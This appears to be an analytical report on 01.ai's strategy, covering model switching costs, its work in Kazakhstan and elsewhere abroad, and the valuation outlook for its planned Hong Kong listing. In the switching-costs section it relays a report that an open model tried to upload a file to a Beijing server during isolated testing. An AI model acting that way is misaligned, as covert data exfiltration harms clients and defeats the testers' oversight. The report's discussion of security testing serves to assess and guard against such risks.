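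Outside China, 01.ai also competes with American developers that install their own models for customers. OpenAI set up a team of forward-deployed engineers in 2025. That September, Anthropic announced a fivefold expansion of its applied AI team, which helps companies use its models. These engineers do much the same work as 01.ai's, but with stronger models and direct access to the people who trained them.

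The two companies compete with 01.ai for only some clients. Neither offers its models in mainland China, and both normally run them in data centres that the client does not control. 01.ai is better placed with a client that must keep its records on its own machines, or that worries about another shutdown like the one in June. With a client that is happy to use the cloud, 01.ai has to win on price, local knowledge or Lee's access to the chief executive.

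### What it costs to switch

Lee's answer to most of these risks is that 01.ai can change models. The new weights are usually free. The work of fitting them into a client's system is not:

| Part of the system | What a change of model requires |
|---|---|
| Data connections and ontology | Little or no change |
| Instructions to the model and its agents | Revision, because models respond differently to the same wording |
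| Fine-tuning | A new training run, though engineers can reuse the examples |
| Hardware | More memory if the new model is larger |
| Accuracy and security tests | A complete repeat |

It is easy to underestimate the work of testing a new model. Suppose the old model answers 95% of a client's questions correctly and the new one only 92%, even though it has better published scores. Engineers who tested both on 400 questions would miss the difference more often than not, because chance can move the results by a few points. With 1,000 questions, they would detect it about four times out of five. If somebody at the client needs ten minutes to check each answer, 1,000 answers take about four working weeks. Later model changes take less work because the engineers can reuse the questions and correct answers, though some answers will go out of date as the client's business changes.

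Security tests are just as necessary. Stan relays a report from the Canadian AI company Cohere that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing while Cohere was testing it in an isolated environment. Engineers can prevent such uploads by blocking the model's internet access, but many agents need some outside connections to work. A client that has approved one Qwen model also has no guarantee that the next will behave the same way.

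These costs affect 01.ai's margins as well as its clients' budgets. If it upgraded each of 20 clients twice a year, it would have to run 40 rounds of testing annually. It could let clients keep their old models instead, but then its engineers would have to support many versions. The best policy is probably to switch only when a new model does something the client will pay for. Downloaded weights make this possible because nobody can force an upgrade.

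Switching also protects 01.ai only while another good open model is available. A single order from Beijing could close the best models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot, so the risk of losing all four is higher than if each company decided independently. In that case, if each had a 30% chance of closing its best models next year, the chance that all four would do so would be less than 1%. If all four did close their models, 01.ai could turn to an American model such as Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026. Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models, so 01.ai would at first fall back about three months, and it would have to persuade Chinese local governments to accept an American model.

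## Selling Chinese AI outside China

Beijing's draft export rules matter to 01.ai because about half of its business is abroad, according to Lee. He told Song in June 2026 that China was certainly the harder market to break into.

### How much of the business is foreign

The outlets that relayed Lee's July interview with Bloomberg differ on what his figure measured. Semafor wrote that international clients made up half of 01.ai's business, while the Hong Kong Economic Journal wrote that about half of its revenue came from outside China, and named Europe and Asia. A month earlier, Song had reported that half of the hundred or so chief executives Lee had met in a year were foreign, though most such meetings do not end in a sale.

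Half of 01.ai's 2025 revenue would be about 125 million yuan ($18 million), whereas half of the lower of its order targets for 2026 would be 750 million yuan. Some of the foreign revenue may also have come from consumer products, which the company was still selling abroad in 2024.

A single contract can change the foreign share of 01.ai's sales. The company has announced a contract worth more than 150 million yuan with a high-tech zone in Neijiang, a city in Sichuan. Suppose it expects to sell 750 million yuan at home and 750 million abroad in one year. If a domestic contract worth 150 million yuan were delayed until the next year, the foreign share would rise from 50% to 56% without any extra foreign sales.

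A prospectus should settle most of this. Hong Kong's accounting standards require a listed company to divide its revenue between its home country and other countries, and to explain how it assigned sales to each. It must also disclose the revenue from any customer that provides 10% or more of the total. Investors would still need to know how much of the foreign revenue comes from 01.ai's joint ventures, and how much the company expects to recur.

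### Why governments want their own AI

Much of 01.ai's foreign work is in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a government can run and control on its own territory. Lee told Song that he had advised many governments before founding 01.ai, so they already trusted him. The governments had different needs but shared a worry that if other countries controlled the technology, models, data and applications, those countries would end up in charge.

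ISSAI (2026), a Kazakh research institute, lists similar concerns about foreign AI in explaining why Kazakhstan built its own language model. A country may lose control of its data, get poor service in its own language, and see most of the profit go abroad. In the essay *The AI-Enabled State*, Lee and two Kazakh officials, Tuleushin and Madiyev, argue that a mid-sized state that relies on one technological power gains clarity at first but becomes dependent later. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of two models in June 2026 showed how suddenly a foreign customer can lose access.

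Open-weight models ease several of these worries because a government can install one in its own data centre and train it further on local laws and language. Companies want similar protection for trade secrets and customer data.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is 01.ai's best-documented foreign client. Lee sits on the country's Council for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev chairs. In October 2025, Tokayev met Lee and heard about the joint launch of AlemLLM, a Kazakh language model, according to *Kazakhstan, Sinovation Ventures discuss AI and startup ecosystem dev't* (Usmanova, 2025).

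It is unclear how much of AlemLLM is 01.ai's work. Astana Hub, a Kazakh technology park, says it "customized" the model to give more helpful answers in Kazakh, which suggests engineers adapted an existing model. AlemLLM has 247 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek's V3. NITEC's *National Artificial Intelligence Platform*, which provides AI to government agencies, lists AlemLLM beside two other national models, KazLLM and Sherkala.

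Kazakhstan's hardware helps explain the appeal of adapting an existing model. The national computing cluster has 512 Nvidia H200 processors, according to Lee and colleagues. Two of them could hold AlemLLM in memory at one byte per parameter. But training a model like DeepSeek's V3 would occupy the entire cluster for more than seven months if an H200 trained at the speed of the H800s DeepSeek used.

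The same essay describes plans for an "AI Chief of Staff" for government leaders that closely resembles Boss AI. It would alert them to urgent tasks, record officials' promises and check those promises against government data. Kazakhstan has already connected more than 100 government databases, which should save a supplier much of the preparatory work. Lee's co-author, Zhaslan Madiyev, is the minister for AI, and his ministry is a potential customer.

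Lee's advice has already led to work for his company. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, a presidential decree provides for carrying out his recommendations on schools. Dobler (2026) reported in *Was will Chinas KI in Kasachstans Schulen?* that 01.ai is building the school platform. The pilot was due to begin on 1 September 2026 in ten small rural schools, with lessons including fourth-grade mathematics.

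Reports differ on the next stage. Euronews (2026) reported a plan to reach 500 of the country's more than 8,000 schools by January 2027. The Times of Central Asia reported a smaller expansion, to 50 schools in November and another 300 in January. Even 500 schools would be about 6% of the total. No results are known yet, but a staged expansion would make the software easy to test, because officials could compare schools that have it with similar schools still waiting for it.

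01.ai also has a joint venture with Kazakhstan, called Q.AI. It is meant to build language models suited to local language, culture and law, and AI systems for government and business, according to the Kazakh newspaper Ak Zhaiyk (2026). Ak Zhaiyk did not report the partners' stakes or how much money they had put in. Q.AI's chief executive, Dmitriy Mun, left his post as Kazakhstan's vice-minister for AI on 22 June, eight days before the newspaper reported his appointment to Q.AI. As vice-minister, he helped draft the country's AI law.

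Mun's experience should help Q.AI sell to the government, but it also exposes the venture to political risk. Lee advises the president, writes with the minister and runs a supplier, and Mun has moved from regulating AI to selling it. 01.ai should disclose in its prospectus whether it and Q.AI won their contracts through open competition, because a later government could reopen any contracts awarded without it.

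Reports of AI use in Kazakhstan can make 01.ai's role look larger than it is. In August, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (2026), Mun said that 16 state bodies were using AI and had used it to process more than 1.2 million citizens' requests. Mun was describing AI use across the government, not the company's sales, and Q.AI was then only about two months old.

Other possible work is at an earlier stage. 01.ai has signed a memorandum of understanding with the energy ministry, which normally records an intention to cooperate without committing the ministry to buy anything. In *Nurlan Zhakupov met with Kai-Fu Lee, CEO of Sinovation Ventures and 01ai* (2026), Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, described talks about using groups of AI agents to improve investment decisions. The fund would be a valuable client. It manages more than $88 billion, according to its account of the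 AI council's May 2026 meeting.

Kazakhstan buys from American companies too. Its prime minister announced a $10 billion package of agreements with Nvidia and the data centre company Firebird. According to Forbes Kazakhstan (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that it was a matter of national security for Kazakhstan to have its own AI. Huang and Lee make similar arguments to the same government, although Nvidia mainly sells hardware and 01.ai sells software that runs on it.

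### Charoen Pokphand, Wuhan and Neijiang

Before turning to software for chief executives, Lee tailored his pitch to each company's industry. He told Song that he would offer a mining company larger reserves, or a livestock farmer fewer dead chickens. Wanfeng Intelligence, the joint venture with Charoen Pokphand, came from that approach. Neither partner is known to have published its stake or the value of any contract.

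The venture may not count as foreign business. Charoen Pokphand is a Thai group, but it has farmed in China for decades. If 01.ai installs software on the group's Chinese farms, the work may be done in China and the revenue may come from there too.

The projects in Wuhan and Neijiang are domestic. In Wuhan, 01.ai is working with Qiaokou District on a "digital intelligence city". Lee told Song that both projects carry out China's "AI+" policy, which encourages the use of AI throughout the economy. 01.ai supplies a platform for building agents, installs it on local machines and then promotes it to state-owned and private companies in the area.

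| Project | Arrangement | Known value | Known progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | Joint launch in Kazakhstan | None | On the platform for government agencies |
| Kazakh rural schools | Government pilot | None | Due to start in ten schools |
| Q.AI | Joint venture with Kazakhstan | None | Chief executive appointed |
| Wanfeng Intelligence | Joint venture with Charoen Pokphand | None | Probable targets, no measured results |
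| Neijiang | Contract with a high-tech zone | More than 150 million yuan | Industrial base launched |
| Wuhan | Partnership with a district | None | No measured results |

The only project with a known price is the Neijiang contract, which is in China, the market Lee finds harder. His claim about foreign revenue could still be true, because companies often keep contract values secret. But the best-known foreign projects are joint ventures, pilots and early agreements, which can take years to produce much revenue. The Neijiang contract is a more ordinary sale, though 01.ai still has to collect payment from a local government body.

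### What local installation leaves unanswered

A client that runs an open-weight model on its own machines still has to trust the people who install it. 01.ai's engineers need wide access to the client's records to build an ontology, and an engineer with an administrator's account could copy those records. Foreign clients may also worry about China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

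Clients can reduce this risk by keeping control of the administrator accounts, giving visiting engineers temporary access and recording what they do. They can also let 01.ai develop the system with invented data and have their own staff connect the real records. That is slower and requires skilled staff, whom many of these clients lack.

Updates create a similar problem. The model's weights may stay the same for years, but the software around them needs repairs, and each repair could introduce a fault or a backdoor. A cautious client would test every update on a separate machine before installing it. If 01.ai stopped supplying updates because of a dispute, a new export rule or bankruptcy, the system would keep running but gradually become less secure. A government can protect itself by demanding the source code and training its own engineers to maintain it. Q.AI could do this for Kazakhstan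 if the contract gives it those rights.

### Restrictions in the markets Lee wants

Lee told Bloomberg that 01.ai would not target American clients because they were wary of Chinese software, Semafor reported. Some of the governments he wants to sell to, or their neighbours, are also wary of it.

European restrictions have mostly concerned data sent to China. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products from state administration. But the warning behind the ban exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, which suits 01.ai's method.

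Remote support is harder to reconcile with European rules. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, largely because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. 01.ai could face the same objection if its engineers in Beijing logged in to a European client's system to fix a fault, even if the data stayed on the client's machines. Boss AI's reports on "people risks" may also cause trouble, because the European Union's AI Act treats many systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk.

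In the Gulf and Asia, much of the pressure to avoid Chinese technology comes from the US government, which controls access to the best chips. The Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using Huawei chips and DeepSeek's model, but her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day.

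Kazakhstan is trying to avoid such a choice. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with supplies of chips and minerals, and the AI Opportunity Partnership, according to Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). The Government of Kazakhstan says Madiyev signed the second agreement in Washington. The country has also joined WAICO, China's organisation for international cooperation on AI.

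*Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) argues that working with both the United States and China gives Kazakhstan influence over rules that are not yet settled, but also describes the danger of doing so. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter to 35 countries, which warned that membership of Pax Silica might be incompatible with membership of rival groups. The department had not sent the letter by early November. If it does, Kazakhstan might have to weigh its work with 01.ai against its supply of American chips.

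The US government's November rule on remote access to American processors could put pressure on Q.AI sooner. Whether the rule applies may depend on how much of the venture 01.ai owns and whether Q.AI uses the national cluster.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

US export controls further complicate selling products built on Zhipu's GLM models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List. Companies need a licence to send Zhipu American chips, software or technology covered by the export rules, and the department normally refuses to grant one.

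The US Entity List restricts what companies can supply to Zhipu but does not stop them from obtaining its technology. 01.ai can therefore download Zhipu's GLM, fine-tune it and install it on a foreign client's Nvidia processors without violating this restriction. The risk of a violation is greater if 01.ai asks Zhipu for help with a fault and sends it controlled American technology in the process.

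Many banks and large companies avoid suppliers blacklisted by Washington, even when the law allows them to buy. A client that depends on American chips or investors may do the same, since it might not want to explain to its American suppliers or investors why it buys AI from a blacklisted company. 01.ai isn't tied to one developer's models, so it can offer such a client DeepSeek or Qwen instead. This flexibility is more useful abroad than in China, although Washington could blacklist those developers too.

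### Too few engineers who can travel

Lee's way of selling worsens the hiring problem he described to Bloomberg, a shortage of engineers who speak English or Arabic and will travel. He told Song that he could meet 30 chief executives in two days in Switzerland. At his estimated success rate of 10% to 15%, that trip would bring in three or four clients. If each client needed five engineers for six months, the trip would occupy 15 to 20 people for that time, at a company with about 240 employees.

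Local joint ventures are a better way to overcome language barriers than AI translation, though translation can help with documents and calls. Q.AI can hire engineers who speak Kazakh and Russian and already live in the country. These engineers may also find it easier to win officials' trust.

But 01.ai would have to share the profits with its partner, and might eventually lose the work. Once local engineers can adapt the models and maintain the software, the government may no longer need a Chinese supplier. To keep earning money from the venture, 01.ai would need contracts that give it a lasting share of the income, or it would have to keep offering products that the local team could not easily build.

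## The Hong Kong listing and how investors price the alternatives

01.ai has to pay for engineers and foreign ventures well before they bring in much income. Lee hopes to raise money by selling shares in Hong Kong in 2027, and investors there have readily funded Chinese AI companies. Xinhua's *AI-related IPOs raise nearly 100 bln HKD in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that AI-related listings raised nearly HK$100 billion (about $12.75 billion) between December 2025 and May 2026, or 55% of the money raised by all new listings. But the best-known of these companies train their own models, so investors may not value 01.ai the same way.

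### From an offshore company to a share sale

Gordon notes that Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one. 01.ai therefore needs approval from both Beijing and the exchange.

| Step | What the company does | 01.ai in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End the offshore structure | Moves ownership from a company registered abroad to one in China | Under way in July; no word that it has finished |
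| Pre-IPO round | Sells shares to private investors | Hangzhou agreed to invest in October; the round is not known to have closed |
| Audited results | Has auditors check its annual accounts | 2025 revenue audited; the 2026 financial year ends in December |
| Approval in Beijing | Files with the China Securities Regulatory Commission | No filing known |
| Exchange review | Submits a draft prospectus, answers questions and passes a hearing | No application known |
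| Share sale | Sets a price, allots shares and starts trading | Lee's target is 2027 |

The two reviews run side by side, because a company has to file in Beijing within three working days of applying in Hong Kong. After the exchange's hearing, the company's banks look for buyers. Some of these, called "cornerstone" investors, commit in advance and agree not to sell for some months. In Zhipu's January sale, eleven cornerstone investors took HK$2.98 billion of the HK$4.3 billion on offer, CGTN reported. Members of the public applied for more than 1,000 times the number of shares available to them.

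01.ai could apply confidentially, as the exchange allows some technology companies to do. Moonshot had done so by early September, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. But 01.ai has probably not applied yet, because Lee seems to want investors to see the 2026 accounts first. "We're aiming for 2027, after the fiscal year-end," he told Bloomberg, as quoted in The Standard.

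It is less clear whether 01.ai's shares will start trading in 2027. In its introduction to Lee's May speech, Huxiu described the target as 交表上市, a phrase that covers both submitting the application and listing. An application in the first half of the year seems realistic. A prospectus normally can't rely on accounts more than six months old, so 01.ai would have to publish its own by the end of June to avoid another audit.

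The queue may cause delays. More than 530 companies had applications pending in March 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*. 钛媒体's *今年投出11个IPO，雷军换了打法* reported that the exchange admitted 130 new companies in the first eleven months of the year, up from 93 a year earlier. At that pace the March queue would take almost four years to clear, although many applicants give up. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* that Moonshot was considering a second listing in Shanghai partly because Hong Kong was so crowded.

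### Why Beijing turned against offshore structures

Offshore holding structures like 01.ai's are called "red-chip" structures. The parent company, often registered in the Cayman Islands, controls the Chinese business through shares or contracts, as the lawyers Huang, Hu and colleagues explain. For decades this gave Chinese start-ups access to foreign money. Since March 2023, such companies have needed approval from the mainland authorities to list.

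In March 2026 the securities regulator went further and began telling some applicants to reorganise first. Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (2026) described this as discouragement rather than a ban. A Beijing lawyer quoted in FT中文网's *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures* estimated that the authorities had asked 70% to 80% of companies applying to list abroad to unwind their red-chip structures. A company can appeal, but it needs a better commercial reason than easier fundraising.

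Advisers quoted in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* thought Beijing wanted to keep American funds out of strategic industries such as AI and reduce the flow of capital abroad. The Financial Times report also mentions China's economic planning agency, which reviewed Meta's deal to buy Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders. An offshore parent makes such sales easier because a foreign buyer can acquire the whole business by buying the parent.

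Companies that hold a lot of personal or "important" data now also find it hard to justify an offshore parent to regulators, according to Conventus Law. 01.ai works with the records of local governments and large manufacturers, so it would have had a weak case for keeping an offshore parent.

The reorganisation can cost early foreign investors money and delay their exit. Suppose a fund owns 5% of 01.ai's offshore company. It could swap that stake for 5% of the Chinese company, but it might owe tax on the exchange and would need Chinese approval to convert its stake into shares that trade in Hong Kong. Chinese company law would also bar it from selling for a year after the listing, possibly until 2028. It could instead sell now to 01.ai or a new investor, but the two sides would have to agree on a price, and the last widely reported valuation dates from 2023.

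It is not known what 01.ai's foreign backers have chosen. Lee has said no investor wants to leave, which suggests most will swap their shares.

Fully unwinding an offshore structure takes 6 to 12 months, according to Caixin Global (2026). Moonshot may have been quicker, even though it had raised $2.2 billion offshore. In mid-April it had not decided whether to unwind, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI Startup StepFun Prepares IPO by Unwinding Offshore Finance Structure* (2026), and it filed its application less than five months later. 01.ai was already reorganising in July, so it could finish in time to apply in the first half of 2027.

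### The Hangzhou investment

On 28 October 2026, 01.ai signed an agreement with state-backed investors from the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district, who will invest hundreds of millions of yuan. In return, 01.ai will set up its headquarters in Linping and build a base there to help companies adopt AI, TechNode reported. The investment is probably at least as large as 01.ai's 2025 revenue.

The Hangzhou money could be the first part of the pre-IPO round, or it could be a separate arrangement, since Chinese local governments often invest in a company to attract its head office, tax payments and jobs. The company publicity in Caijing says the deal came at a key point in 01.ai's "Pre-IPO" plans but never calls it the pre-IPO round. In July, Lee expected that round to close around the time of the first annual results, which cannot appear before 2027.

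Neither side has disclosed what share of 01.ai the investors will get, so the deal's known terms aren't enough to calculate a new valuation. If the investors paid 300 million yuan for 5%, 01.ai would be worth 6 billion yuan, or HK$6.9 billion. If the same sum bought 10%, the company would be worth half as much.

State investors usually find it simpler to own shares in a Chinese company than in a Cayman one. Two of Reuters' sources said StepFun gave up its offshore structure partly because it had so much state money. Hangzhou may therefore have given 01.ai another reason to finish its reorganisation.

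The deal could also bring in clients. Caijing's article presents Hangzhou's many private manufacturers as possible users of 01.ai's software. Buyers of the shares will want to know how many of the resulting orders come from bodies that the same governments own, because 01.ai might not win similar orders elsewhere.

01.ai is not known to have announced any further investment by early December.

### Does 01.ai meet the exchange's thresholds?

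Since 2023, Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules has allowed technology companies in eligible fields, including AI, to list without meeting the ordinary financial tests. *Tech pioneers flocking to Hong Kong thanks to revamped listing rules* (Ng, 2026) reported in June that a surge of Chapter 18C listings had helped Hong Kong overtake New York in money raised.

| Route | Minimum market value | Minimum revenue in the latest audited year |
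|---|---|---|
| Ordinary revenue test | HK$4 billion | HK$500 million |
| Chapter 18C, "Commercial Company" | HK$6 billion, temporarily HK$4 billion | HK$250 million |
| Chapter 18C, "Pre-Commercial Company" | HK$10 billion, temporarily HK$8 billion | None, but higher research spending |

01.ai's 2025 revenue of 250 million yuan was about HK$287 million at mid-2026 exchange rates, 15% above the minimum for a Commercial Company. However, the exchange counts only revenue from the specialist technology business, according to JD Supra. If more than about 32 million yuan came from other work, such as general consulting, 01.ai would have fallen short of the minimum.

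The 2026 accounts should give 01.ai more room. If half of the 1.5 billion yuan of orders Lee wants for 2026 became revenue that year, the company would report about HK$861 million. It would then pass the ordinary revenue test and not need Chapter 18C, as long as investors valued it at HK$4 billion or more.

If 01.ai does need to list under Chapter 18C, its decision to stop training models could become a problem, because applicants must show that research and development is a major activity and expense. For a Commercial Company, this spending must normally be at least 15% of operating spending. 01.ai can count the development of Wance AI, but it would have to separate that work from what its engineers do for individual clients.

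The exchange also expects experienced, independent investors to have backed a Chapter 18C applicant for at least a year before it applies. Lee's firm, Sinovation, would presumably not count as independent. Hangzhou's investment won't meet the one-year condition until late October 2027. Alibaba, an early shareholder, may therefore matter to the listing.

The exchange introduced the lower market-value thresholds for three years from 1 September 2024 (Yiu, in *Hong Kong eases listing thresholds for tech firms, SPAC deals*), so they are due to expire in the middle of 01.ai's target year. It amended Chapter 18C again in July 2026, in a reform meant to compete with New York and the mainland for fast-growing Chinese companies, according to Charltons' *Revised HKEX Listing Rules Take Effect on 24 July 2026*. Since the aim was to attract more listings, the amendments are unlikely to have made it harder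 for 01.ai to list under the chapter.

The same reform made it easier for companies to list with shares that give their founders extra votes. A company now needs a market value of HK$20 billion, or HK$6 billion with revenue of HK$600 million, about half of what the exchange previously required (HKEX). 01.ai might qualify on its 2026 results, though Lee has not said he wants such shares.

### Where the AI Tigers and DeepSeek stand

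| Company | Exchange and status | Money raised or sought | Earlier value | Latest known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Hong Kong, listed 8 January 2026 | HK$4.3 billion in the listing | HK$57 billion on the first day | $66 billion (about HK$517 billion), early September |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong, listed 9 January 2026 | About HK$4.8 billion in the listing | Just over HK$100 billion on the first day | HK$193 billion on 22 June, before a sharp fall |
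| Moonshot | Hong Kong, filed by early September | Seeking $3 billion | $4.3 billion, December 2025 | $50 billion, September |
| DeepSeek | Shanghai, possibly from the second quarter of 2027 | $7.4 billion privately | Over $50 billion, June | About $74 billion, September |
| StepFun | Hong Kong, preparing to file in July | Over 5 billion yuan privately | Up to $6 billion, February | $10 billion planned for the listing |
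| Baichuan | No filing known | – | – | – |
| 01.ai | Hong Kong, planned for 2027 | Hundreds of millions of yuan from Hangzhou | Over $1 billion, 2023 | Not disclosed |

The September valuations of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot come from China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Moonshot's valuation had risen almost twelvefold in about nine months. 01.ai's last widely reported valuation is a fiftieth of Moonshot's latest, but it predates both the boom and 01.ai's change of business.

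Private and public valuations aren't strictly comparable. A few investors set a private valuation when they buy a small stake, often with special rights such as getting their money back first. Trading on a stock exchange updates a public company's price every few seconds, although that price can also mislead if few shares are available to trade.

### How Zhipu and MiniMax diverged

Zhipu and MiniMax listed a day apart, and their shares moved similarly until March. On 22 June Zhipu closed with a market value of HK$1.07 trillion, more than five times MiniMax's HK$193 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *跻身“万亿俱乐部”* (2026). Zhipu's shares had risen about twentyfold since its listing.

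In June, users outside the United States lost access to Anthropic's best models, which did much to lift Zhipu's shares. Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to all users within hours of the news, according to Huxiu's *智谱六个月内市值突破万亿港元，同期MiniMax股价腰斩* (2026). GLM-5.2 then ranked first on a programming leaderboard among the models people could use. MiniMax raised the price of its M3 model but halved it within a week, whereas customers kept buying more from Zhipu after it raised prices.

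The supply of shares also affected prices. The cornerstone investors' commitments not to sell ran out in July, but even then less than 10% of Zhipu's shares were free to trade. Zhipu is registered in China, so its earlier shareholders should be unable to sell before January 2027. For MiniMax, a Cayman company, Huxiu calculated that 46% of shares would be free in July and 65% in October, many of them held by financial investors with large profits to take. 钛媒体's *解禁日一涨一跌，智谱和MiniMax的分化之路* (2026) reported that MiniMax had lost about 70% of its peak value by 10 July.

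After its reorganisation, 01.ai will be in the same position as Zhipu. Few shares may be available to trade in the first year after listing, which can push up the price while demand is strong. The early investors would then all become free to sell at about the same time.

Zhipu didn't keep its June gains, and by early September its market value had halved to about HK$517 billion. Both companies fell by more than 10% on 15 October. On the morning of 2 December, Zhipu's shares went from a gain of over 4% to a loss of over 10%, as 东方财富网's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026) reported.

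Two days later the shares jumped, after MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on the evening of 3 December. At 10:03 the next morning MiniMax's shares were up 48% and Zhipu's 20%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). By 10:29 the gains had shrunk to 15% and 7%, according to 东方财富网's *港股AI概念走强，MiniMax发布2.74万亿参数旗舰模型M4* (2026).

A company that trains models can apparently add a large part of its market value with one release. 01.ai has no such releases, so its shares may be steadier but less exciting to investors. It could still benefit from MiniMax's M4, because MiniMax is releasing the weights and 01.ai could adapt the model for its clients.

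### Market value divided by revenue

Investors often value companies that make losses by dividing market value by annual revenue. The result depends heavily on which revenue they use, as Zhipu's market value of $66 billion in early September shows:

| Revenue used for Zhipu | Amount | Market value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $106 million | About 620 |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | $218 million | About 300 |
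| August 2026, annualised | $1.6 billion | About 41 |

In June, Huxiu put Zhipu's market value at about 500 times its annualised revenue from March, compared with multiples of 34 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. It estimated that Zhipu's revenue would have to double every year for five or six years to justify that price. But Zhipu's annualised revenue rose more than sixfold between March and August while its market value fell by half, so the multiple dropped to 41. Moonshot's multiple was similar in August, at up to 50.

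These multiples would give absurd results for 01.ai. At about 620 times its 2025 revenue, it would be worth nearly $23 billion, even though Lee doesn't expect anything like Zhipu's growth. In August he asked the market to see 01.ai as a company that helps others adopt AI, not as a model company, 金融界 reported. He also said 01.ai would list as soon as it met the conditions and wasn't chasing a high valuation.

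Companies that sell AI software to other organisations make a better comparison. Fourth Paradigm, Mininglamp and Deepexi all do this and have listed in Hong Kong. The table uses their revenue in the last full year before listing and their offering prices, because 01.ai will also have to set an offering price. For Palantir, it uses 2025 revenue and the share price at the end of that year.

| Company | Date | Market value | Revenue | Multiple |
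|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Paradigm | September 2023 | About HK$26 billion | 3.08 billion yuan | 8 |
| Mininglamp | November 2025 | About HK$20 billion | 1.38 billion yuan | 14 |
| Deepexi | October 2025 | About HK$8.7 billion | 243 million yuan | 33 |
| Palantir | December 2025 | About $425 billion | $4.48 billion | 95 |

Deepexi is the closest match in size, with almost the same revenue as 01.ai had in 2025. Deepexi's and Mininglamp's shares both more than doubled on their first day of trading, and so did their price-to-revenue multiples.

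The values below apply the four multiples to 01.ai. They are an illustration, not a forecast, and are based on assumed 2026 revenue of half the 1.5 billion yuan order target.

| Multiple | Value on 2025 revenue (HK$287 million) | Value on assumed 2026 revenue (HK$861 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (Fourth Paradigm) | HK$2.3 billion | HK$6.9 billion |
| 14 (Mininglamp) | HK$4.0 billion | HK$12 billion |
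| 33 (Deepexi) | HK$9.5 billion | HK$28 billion |
| 95 (Palantir) | HK$27 billion | HK$82 billion |

The highest value is about 36 times the lowest. If investors applied Fourth Paradigm's multiple to 01.ai's 2025 revenue, the company would be too small for any of the exchange's listing routes above. To match its 2023 valuation of $1 billion (HK$7.8 billion), it would need a multiple of 27 on 2025 revenue but only 9 on the revenue assumed for 2026. Winning orders and turning them into revenue quickly would therefore help 01.ai more than persuading investors that it is China's Palantir.

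### Why no single multiple fits

A multiple of revenue is a shortcut for a guess about future profit. Roughly,

*m* = *g* × *p* × *e*

where *m* is the multiple, *g* is the number of times revenue will grow before growth slows, *p* is the share of revenue left as net profit at that point, and *e* is the price investors will then pay for each unit of annual profit.

If investors will pay 25 times annual profit, a software company that keeps 25% of its revenue as profit can justify a price of 33 times current revenue if its revenue grows a little more than fivefold. A project business that keeps 8% would need its revenue to grow more than sixteenfold to justify the same multiple. This calculation overstates the value of both companies because it ignores how long investors must wait and the chance that the growth never comes.

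Palantir kept 36% of its 2025 revenue as net profit, so investors could at least see that its business worked. 01.ai has not yet broken even, and any revenue it earns from reselling servers or from slow-paying local governments should be valued at a lower multiple than software subscription revenue.

Investors can soon compare 01.ai with another company in nearly the same business. Scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded Wenge (中科闻歌) in 2017. It sells decision-making software to companies and government bodies and also builds models of a client's business. It passed its Hong Kong listing hearing in June 2026 with 2025 revenue of 405 million yuan and a gross margin of 51%, according to 中华网's *中科闻歌通过港交所上市聆讯* (2026). Its existing clients spent 39.5% more in 2025 than in 2024. 01.ai has not published a comparable figure. If its prospectus shows a similar rise, investors will have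 good reason to value it as a software company, even if each installation still takes a lot of work.
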